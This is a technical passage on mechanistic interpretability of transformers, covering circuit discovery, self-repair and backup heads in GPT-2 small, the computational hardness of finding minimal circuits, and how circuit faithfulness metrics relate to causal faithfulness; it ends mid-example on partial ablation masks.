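Brunello and colleagues score whole paths from input to output instead of edges. GPT-2 small has too many paths to test them all. At each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion. Their method builds paths backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no extension has a larger effect than the partial path itself. The method did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5, where Brunello and colleagues suspect the search found too few edges.

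*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a method designed to account for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its circuits stayed much closer to the full model's behaviour than those of a rival method, MAttr. The sum of 1 − CMD, where CMD measures the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. A perfect match would give 12. However, MAttr recovered performance with smaller circuits on average.

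### How many runs would interactions require?

The number of runs an investigator needs depends on how the edges interact. For a fixed pair of prompts, let f(R) be the model's score when we ablate the set of edges R. With m edges there are 2ᵐ possible sets, and in general we can't infer the value of f for one set from its values for the others, so knowing f completely would take 2ᵐ runs.

If the effects of different edges simply add up, 1 + m runs are enough: one with nothing ablated and one for each edge. If edges can interact, but only in pairs, we can write

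f(R) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ,

where the first sum covers the edges in R and the second covers the pairs of edges in R. There are 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 unknown coefficients. Each run gives one equation, so in general we need that many runs. Ablating nothing, each edge and each pair is sufficient, because the interaction between edges i and j is

aᵢⱼ = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅).

For the OR gate this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For an AND gate, where ablating either edge alone reduces the score from 1 to 0, it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

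| Assumption | Runs for m edges | Runs for 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1 + m | 32,001 |
| Only pairs interact | 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 | 512,016,001 |
| Anything can interact | 2ᵐ | about 10⁹⁶³³ |

At a thousand runs per second, 512 million runs would take about six days for one pair of prompts and about eight years for 500 pairs. Whole components require far fewer runs. Measuring all the pairwise interactions among GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs would take 12,247 runs, and adding three-way interactions would raise this to 632,867. Fewer runs can be enough if most of the coefficients are zero, because an experimenter can then test many edges together.

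The assumption that only pairs interact can also be false. If any one of three heads is enough for the task, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and all the pairwise coefficients are zero. The formula would then wrongly predict that ablating all three has no effect either.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even if measuring the model took no time, there might be no fast way to find the best subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network found in a transformer's MLP layers. Given a network, one input and a number u, the task is to find a circuit, here a set of at most u neurons, that produces the same output as the whole network on that input.

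They prove that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is also NP-complete when the other neurons' activations are replaced with values from other inputs, as in patching. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean testing it on every input.

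Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits does not help much. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is also W[1]-hard, a form of hardness from parameterised complexity. Under standard assumptions, this means that the exponential part of the running time cannot depend only on quantities such as depth or circuit size. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit's, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

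A weaker goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is one that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. This is easy. We can list the neurons and remove them in order. The behaviour is intact when we have removed none and broken when we have removed them all, so at some point in the list one further removal breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about 15 tests for a list of 32,491 neurons. But the circuit left just before that removal may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

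Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but, since it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems. They think this helps explain why heuristic methods sometimes return circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on inputs outside the dataset.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that finding the smallest circuit is hard in any particular trained network. Training might produce a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs apply most directly to circuits of neurons. They do not establish whether accepting an approximately correct output, as circuit researchers usually do, would make the problem easier.

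Hadad and colleagues find circuits using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal always breaks the behaviour. In the OR gate, A and B together form a blocking set, so any working circuit must contain at least one of them. If the test is monotonic, the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest possible circuit. Finding that set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often succeed in practice. The blocking sets have to be found first, and Hadad and colleagues searched only for those with up to three components. Even that search can be large, since GPT-2 small has almost six trillion sets of three edges.

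To make the test monotonic, Hadad and colleagues require a proof that the circuit matches the network across a continuous range of inputs and of ablation values. Proving the match for the inputs alone took about 50 minutes per circuit on a small image classifier, compared with a quarter of a second for ordinary testing on samples. The circuits found with proofs had 19 components on average, compared with 16 for those found with ordinary testing. Fewer than half of the circuits that passed ordinary testing matched the network across the whole range.

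## Do transformers contain pathways that cancel or compensate?

Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together, so we can't assume that one pathway would offset another only by coincidence. Experiments on language models have found components that push the output in opposite directions, components that compensate when another is ablated, and components that duplicate each other. All of these can make a pathway look less important than it is, but they have different causal graphs, and different interventions reveal them.

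### Three small causal graphs

Because every activation in a network is a function of the input, there are independences that the graph does not imply. Pathways that cancel or compensate for each other may create more.

Suppose the information that Mary is the right answer, X, reaches two attention heads. In the normal run, head A adds 3 to the logit difference Y and head N subtracts 1, so the causal paths are X → A → Y and X → N → Y. X still raises Y by 2 in total, so causal faithfulness holds. It would fail only if the two contributions cancelled exactly. Ablating each head separately reveals the opposing effects, because Y falls by 3 without A and rises by 1 without N.

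In self-repair, A affects Y directly and also through a later head B, which is the same triangle as in the birth control example. Suppose B contributes nothing to Y in the normal run but contributes 2.5 when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers Y by 3 directly and raises it by 2.5 through B, for a total effect of −0.5. This nearly violates causal faithfulness. If B contributed 3, the two effects would cancel exactly and faithfulness would be violated. An experimenter can isolate the direct effect by ablating A while holding B at its normal output, which makes Y fall by 3.

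In redundancy, A and B each have an arrow to Y but none to each other, and either is enough to make Y equal 1. Ablating one changes nothing while the other is active. Holding B at its normal output doesn't reveal A's effect, because B's output never depended on A, so the experimenter has to ablate both. Redundancy doesn't violate causal faithfulness if A and B vary independently. For example, if each is active on a random half of prompts, Y is always 1 when A is active but only half the time when A is inactive. Y is independent of A only when B is active, a context-specific independence.

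| Pattern | Arrows | Causal faithfulness | Intervention that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing contributions | X → A → Y, X → N → Y | Holds unless the two routes cancel exactly | Ablate each head and record the sign |
| Self-repair | A → Y, A → B → Y | Nearly violated; exactly if repair is complete | Ablate A with B held fixed |
| Redundancy | A → Y, B → Y | Holds if A and B vary independently | Ablate A and B together |

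One pair of heads can both cancel and compensate. Suppose head N reads head A's output and subtracts a third of it from the output Y. In the normal run, A contributes 3 to Y and N contributes −1. Ablating A also removes N's subtraction, so Y falls by 2 instead of 3.

### From backup heads to LayerNorm

The first evidence came from the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information to the end of the prompt. There, three heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. When the researchers knocked out the three name movers, other heads began to copy the name instead. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, all in the last three layers.

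McDougall and colleagues later explained what one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, does on text in general. If earlier layers predict a word that appears in the context, the head lowers that prediction. They called this copy suppression. It leads to self-repair, as described above, because ablating the heads that make the prediction leaves less to suppress.

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that ablating a whole attention layer could cause later layers to compensate. They named this the Hydra effect.

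In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair on text from the pretraining distribution and found that part of it comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to the stream's size before the transformer computes its logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and amplifies what remains. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 5, and removing it shrinks the scale by 5%. The remaining 4 becomes 4/0.95, or about 4.21, so LayerNorm recovers about a fifth of the loss.

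To isolate the effect of the LayerNorm scale, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze the outputs of all later components, letting only the scale change. This recovered a significant part of the logit difference compared with freezing the scale too. They also described anti-erasure, in which later components that normally subtract from a prediction subtract less after the ablation.

### How much of the loss does the model make up?

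In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group of heads in the IOI circuit contributed before and after removing the three name movers. They projected each head's output onto the direction that separates the two names, using 96 prompts for each of four random seeds.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
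| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The direct effect of removing the name movers is −2.52 and the total effect is −0.28, so the indirect effect must be about +2.24. The rest of the model therefore offsets 89% of the direct loss, which is a near-violation of causal faithfulness. The total effect is still easy to measure in a network because each run is exact.

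The table also shows that in the intact model, the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77, about a quarter of what the name movers and backups add.

The documented backups account for only about half of the compensation. The other half comes from the remaining heads, whose combined contribution changes from negative to positive. These heads include the negative name movers, so we would expect a change in this direction from copy suppression, but Gong and colleagues do not report how much of it the negative name movers explain. LayerNorm may also explain some of the change in the backups and the other heads, because Gong and colleagues computed each run's contributions using that run's own scale.

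Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs tests whether the backups cause the repair. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution. The drop may have been smaller than the increase because components after the backups could still adjust and LayerNorm still amplified what remained.

Ablating the groups together gives a similar picture:

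| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

More than half of the joint effect of the eleven heads comes from an interaction between the two groups, which ablating either group alone would not reveal. Ablating all eleven heads still leaves a logit difference of about 1.27 and an accuracy of 71%, so these heads are probably not the only route to the answer.

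### Finding a backup that has no effect yet

An investigator who doesn't already know the backups has a harder problem. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient to find them. In their construction, the score for the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 if the main pathway is present and 0 if not, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q is 1, the score is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation has the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Once q is 0, the score equals b, so ablating the backup removes the behaviour and ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

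The two heads have different causal roles but give identical data, so their roles are not identifiable from the data. The formula for the score is also an OR gate, because the score is 1 if either q or b is 1.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate head twice:

1. It ablates the candidate in the intact model and measures how much the model's output distribution changes.
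2. It removes the main set of heads, here the three name movers, then ablates the candidate as well and measures the further change.
3. It subtracts the first measurement from the second and ranks the heads by the difference.

The change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads. Measuring the pairwise interactions separately would take 567 runs over the prompts for the 141 candidates and would leave out the higher-order ones. Conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs, but it cannot separate the interactions, and some of them may cancel in the sum.

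The method ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating single heads in the intact model and 67% for the best gradient method tested there. Its top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty included about six.

The comparison with gradients covers only some gradient methods. Gong and colleagues tested a form of EAP-IG that varies one attention layer at a time, and it scored 58%. The version that blends two prompts changes all the components together, which is why it assigned credit to both heads in the OR gate of the previous section.

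The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They found five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation ranked these heads above others 98% of the time, compared with 44% for single ablation.

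The evidence outside IOI is weaker. Across twelve combinations of prompt template and removed heads in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was 0.12. In eight other models, four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were removed along with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones in every model. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage, compared with 6.9 times for a refined gradient method that never removes the main set. The case for removing the main set first is therefore strong for the IOI backups but much less clear for induction.

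### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify edges by how they combine at the receiving component. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, in which each edge contributes separately. The table shows the logical value for two edges and, in brackets, the receiver's measured effect on GPT-2 small's output, as a KL divergence.

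| First edge | Second edge | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.28) | 2 (0.65) |
| Kept | Ablated | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.27) | 1 (0.32) |
| Ablated | Kept | 0 (0.04) | 1 (0.27) | 1 (0.36) |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom row. As in the earlier example, an AND gate is revealed only by noising one edge, and an OR gate only by denoising one edge. Either method reveals an ADDER gate, which has roughly half its maximum effect when one edge is kept.

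A greedy search does slightly better than testing each edge separately. It keeps one edge of an OR gate under noising, as ACDC did in the previous section, and one edge of an AND gate under denoising.

| Search | AND edges found | OR edges found | ADDER edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, each edge separately | Both | Neither | Both |
| Noising, greedy | Both | One | Both |
| Denoising, each edge separately | Neither | Both | Both |
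| Denoising, greedy | One | Both | Both |

Chen and colleagues use this to sort edges. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. The KL values above are not an independent test of the three types, since the sorting already selects edges that behave roughly this way.

In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input both from a head that detects repeated words and from one that attends to the previous word. This pattern fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable backups.

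Searching with both noising and denoising takes at most twice the computation of using one. On IOI, Chen and colleagues removed circuits of 1,000 edges from the model and measured its remaining accuracy. It was 39% after they removed the circuit that EAP found by noising alone, and 26% after they removed the one it found with both interventions. For ACDC, the figures were 40% and 33%. The combined searches evidently found more of the routes that the model can use.

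The three gates don't cover every way edges can interact, and Chen and colleagues mention XOR as one they leave out. Changing either input of a two-input XOR changes the output, whatever the starting values, so noising and denoising would both find the edges and the method would label them ADDER. It would also label opposing contributions ADDER, since KL divergence does not show whether an edge makes the right answer more or less likely.

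Both interventions can miss a completely dormant backup. Suppose A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B is 1 only if the prompt is clean and A is 0, and the score is A + B. B is 0 in both ordinary runs, so swapping its value between them changes nothing, and neither intervention finds it, although denoising finds A. An experimenter has to ablate A first to see B's contribution, as conditional co-ablation does. The backups in GPT-2 small are easier to detect because they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

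### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies long-standing philosophical work on these problems to interpretability. Most circuit methods assume a counterfactual theory of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A.

The theory has trouble with overdetermination, which is the structure of redundancy. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the theory counts neither throw as a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would otherwise have broken it a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

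Preemption may be easier to handle than overdetermination, because an investigator can ablate the components already found and see which others begin to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to start from. Mueller expects overdetermination to be common in neural networks, since engineers can often prune or compress them without much loss of performance. This evidence is indirect, because pruning may also remove parts that never did anything.

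Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducks only because of the boulder and survives only because he ducks, but he would also have survived without the boulder. This is another cancelling triangle, because the boulder threatens the hiker directly and protects him by making him duck.

Transitivity from A through B to C is guaranteed if every path from A to C goes through B and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller thinks these conditions will rarely hold for neurons or heads, because so many others act in parallel. A head can therefore strongly affect a second head that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output.

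This matters for methods that keep only components with a measurable effect on the final answer. An earlier study had looked for the circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit it found included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained where that feature's information came from. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the outcome. The new graph had features for individual numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that.

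Including every such local dependence would make circuits enormous. The same search also found features for numbers in citations, which probably reflect the dataset more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependences and using more varied data to filter out the incidental ones.

Mueller argues that a model may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so the components missing from a circuit would be missing systematically. This is a reason not to accept a few omissions for the sake of a small circuit. Circuit methods also leave out any component whose effect falls below a threshold. They can therefore miss a partly redundant head, even though effects in neural networks come in degrees and such a head should have some measurable effect.

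### Is compensation an artefact of ablation?

Models are trained without ablating heads, so setting a head's output to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurred during training. Their response might then reveal little about how the model normally works. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, can have the same problem. Mueller cites Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle and whose mean is the centre, a value they never take.

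If self-repair were a reaction to abnormal activations, we might expect it to be weak for small changes and to appear suddenly for large ones. Gong and colleagues tested this by scaling down the name movers' output in steps. They tracked the size of the backups' output relative to the intact model, and did the same for randomly chosen heads.

| Name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Backups' output | Random heads' output |
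|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.150 | 1.006 |

The backups respond almost in proportion to the loss. Removing a quarter of the name movers' output should directly lower the logit difference by about 0.63, a quarter of 2.52, but it fell by only 0.08. The model therefore compensated for roughly 87% of a fairly mild disturbance, about the same share as for complete removal. This is probably the best evidence against the objection.

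The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to general disruption. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers and changed the output distribution by a similar amount. When they used the 16 closest matches in place of the name movers, conditional co-ablation ranked the documented backups above other heads only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

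LayerNorm could in principle produce a response to almost any ablation. But when Gong and colleagues fixed its scale at the values from the intact model, the backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects. The average growth for the other heads became negative, so the backup heads stood out more clearly.

Conditional co-ablation ranked the backups correctly between 96% and 97% of the time when the ablated outputs were replaced with means, values from other prompts and positions, or random values of similar size, compared with 94% for zeros. The choice of replacement therefore hardly affects which heads look like backups, though it may still affect the amount of repair.

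A more direct test would check, without ablation, whether the backups contribute more on prompts where the name movers contribute less, as they should if compensation is part of normal processing. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' activity correlates with that of the name movers across intact runs, strongly enough to rank them above other heads 93% of the time. However, they used the absolute value of the correlation, so this result doesn't show whether the backups are more active when the name movers are more active or when they are less active.

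## Is a faithful circuit the same thing as causal faithfulness?

Circuit researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. They run the model to compute a faithfulness score for that one subgraph. Causal faithfulness shares little with this except the name. It is the assumption that every independence in the data distribution follows from the complete causal graph. The assumption either holds or fails, and an investigator using PC has to make it before looking at any data.

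The two are related because pathways that cancel each other out violate causal faithfulness and can also let a circuit that omits them get a perfect faithfulness score.

### Computing the score

Let F(C) be the average task score, such as the logit difference, when we ablate everything outside the circuit C. F(M) is the score of the full model and F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Hanna and colleagues normalise the circuit's score so that they can compare tasks:

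(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one that does only as well as the fully ablated model scores 0. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0.

Wang and colleagues found a gap |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.46 for their IOI circuit. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit's was 3.10. If F(∅) is 0, the normalised score is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. Zero is a reasonable baseline for their mean ablation, which removes the information about which name is right. But suppose the ablated activations came from prompts with the two names swapped. The fully ablated model's logit difference would then be about −3.56, and the same gap of 0.46 would give a score of 6.66/7.12, or 0.94.

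The KL version compares whole output distributions, averaged over prompts:

E[KL(M(x) ‖ C(x))]

A KL divergence of 0 is a perfect match, and larger values are worse. It can reveal differences that don't change the logit difference. Suppose the circuit gives "Mary" a logit of 4, "John" 0 and some third word 4, and that two omitted edges each add 3, one to "Mary" and one to "John". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4 with or without those edges, but the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 94% and the circuit gives it 50%. The KL divergence is about 0.5.

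KL divergence is also never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot offset each other as they can in the gap that Wang and colleagues report, which is the difference between two averages.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues added two criteria because redundancy can hide an omission. A circuit C is complete if it and the full model stay similar when we knock out the same components from both. For every set K of components in C, the incompleteness score

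|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". Take an OR gate in which either A or B is enough for a score of 1. The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But if K is A, the circuit scores 0 and the full model still scores 1 through B, so the incompleteness score is 1.

Minimality requires every component v to be useful at least some of the time. There should be a set K of other components in the circuit for which

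|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In the circuit with both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing. If K is B, though, removing A as well takes the score from 1 to 0, so A counts as necessary.

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small incompleteness scores. They then searched greedily for the worst sets and found scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit did better on minimality, since each head, for some K, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total.

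### Four small cases

Neither kind of faithfulness implies the other. Let X be a signal that is 1 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. Each component reads X and adds its contribution to the output Y. Each component and the output also have independent noise of the same small size, because determinism alone can violate causal faithfulness. The contributions below are averages on clean prompts, and ablating an edge sets its contribution to 0.

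| Contributions to Y | Edges in the circuit | Causal faithfulness | Circuit's normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A +4, B +0.1 | A | Holds | 0.98 |
| A +2, B +2 | A | Holds | 0.50 |
| A +4, P +3, N −3 | A | Fails | 1.00 |
| A +4, P +3, N −3 | A and P | Fails | 1.75 |

In the third row, P and N both carry information from X to Y, but their contributions cancel, so X and Y are independent given A. The graph does not imply this independence, because the paths through P and N are still open, so causal faithfulness fails. Because of the same cancellation, ablating both edges leaves the output at 4, and the circuit scores 1 although it omits two causes.

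The omission doesn't show up under the other criteria either. If we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the incompleteness score is 0. The circuit is also minimal, since removing A destroys the behaviour. KL divergence would be zero too if P and N cancel in every logit. Adding one of the missing causes makes the score worse, as the last row shows, so an investigator who adds edges one at a time has a reason to leave both out.

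Exact cancellation is unnecessary. If N contributed −2.9, causal faithfulness would hold, and the circuit with only A would still score 4/4.1, or 0.98.

Causal faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that cancellation requires a coincidence. That defence is weaker here because the search chooses which edges to exclude. Twenty edges with effects between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, each with a total effect between −20 and 20, so some subsets will almost certainly sum to nearly zero. Searching for the smallest circuit that preserves the output partly means searching for such subsets to exclude.

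A real case in the IOI work resembles the third row. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the negative name movers and the backups. The simpler circuit was closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for their circuit. In the intact model, the backups raise the logit difference slightly and the negative name movers lower it, so the omissions probably offset each other in part. The completeness test exposed the problem here, even with random sets, because the omitted heads respond when the name movers are removed. The test doesn't detect P and N because they don't respond to anything in the circuit.

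Hanna and colleagues suspect something similar in a task where GPT-2 small completes "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems". EAP-IG with a KL loss found a circuit of 2,000 edges that matched the full model, but no circuit based on exact patching scores did as well. The EAP-IG circuit may have matched the model by leaving out important heads that lower the right answer's score. To reduce this risk, they rank edges by the absolute size of their effect. Choosing the edges with the most positive effects would give circuits that perform better but leave out the opposing components.

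### How much does the score depend on the ablation?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what values to insert
- at which token positions to insert them
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
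- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier papers, and no two had made the same choices.

They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they used edge ablation with mean values and the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well above 100%, although this combination best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about how the circuit works. Ablating at all token positions lowered the score. Using resampled activations instead of means also lowered it, but the difference was statistically significant only when ablating whole heads. Hanna and colleagues had expected mean ablation and patching to give similar results.

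The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Averaging the ratios also gave much higher scores than dividing the averages on the IOI data.

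Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero there. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can get a good average if prompts on which it is far too strong offset prompts on which it is far too weak. They recommend evaluating circuits on the worst cases as well as the average.

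Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different things. One of their examples is a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its algorithm is known because its weights come from a program. One edge carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge, but resampling leaves it intact because positions are the same on every prompt. The circuits with and without the edge are both correct, for slightly different tasks. Similarly, zero ablation would require an IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name, while mean ablation leaves that in place.

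This isn't surprising in causal terms, since a direct effect in a nonlinear system depends on the values of the other inputs. A figure such as 87% therefore has no clear meaning unless the researchers also report the ablation they used. Comparing two circuits found with different ablations can be misleading for the same reason.

### Testing published circuits

A score of 0.87 also needs a point of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. They measured circuit faithfulness by squaring the error on each prompt before averaging, which stops errors in opposite directions from offsetting each other. Three of their tests are deliberately strict:

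- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. It fails if the data show that the true share is outside 40–60%.
- Independence: after we remove the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate what an irrelevant edge does, they add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new edges.

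| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test is not necessarily serious, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Like the normalised score, the independence test can miss omitted causes that cancel out. In the example with P and N, removing A leaves 3 − 3 = 0 on every clean prompt, so the test would not detect the two omitted causes. Shi and colleagues did not measure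 how often their equivalence and independence tests pass circuits that should fail.

The minimality results are more informative. Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on the circuit's faithfulness. As more edges were removed, the IOI circuit's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which Shi and colleagues connect with the negative name movers. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backup heads. Wang and colleagues would count a backup head as necessary if it mattered after some other knockout, but Shi and colleagues remove each edge while the rest of the circuit is intact.

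Despite these failures, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

However, damage alone turned out to be a poor measure. Ablating the entire model with activations from corrupted prompts changed the IOI and Greater-Than scores less than ablating only the circuit did. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuits were not robust to changes in the experimental setup, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' results.

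### Circuits that pruning creates

Pruning can produce a circuit that performs a task in a way the full model does not. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero, then pruned them to find small circuits for narrow tasks. A researcher who replicated this work in 2026 confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller than those in ordinary models and looked interpretable, but several of the circuits misrepresented the model.

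The clearest evidence comes from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The real task is to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The nonsense version instead required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The full model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the choice of which nodes to remove must have created most of the behaviour.

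Another task was to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits evidently used the second rule, because they gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

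LayerNorm probably contributed by amplifying what was left after pruning, as it does in self-repair. Freezing its scale at the full model's values made the circuits larger, and improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

This criticism applies to the pruning method more than to training with sparse weights. The pruning minimised the error on the task and never compared the circuit's output with the full model's. The nonsense circuit would have failed a KL comparison, but a circuit that omits a cancelling pair would still have passed.

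### Ablating at random and against an adversary

A cancelling pair stays hidden as long as we ablate both edges completely or leave both alone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use partial ablations to prevent this. Their method breaks a model's weight matrices into many simple subcomponents and trains a second network to predict each subcomponent's importance g, between 0 and 1, for each token. They multiply each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully active, while one with importance 0 can be fully active, absent or anything in between. Training keeps the KL divergence between the original model and the masked one small, whichever masks they draw.

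Applied to the earlier example, with A kept and importance 0 for P and N, the output is

4 + 3m_P − 3m_N.

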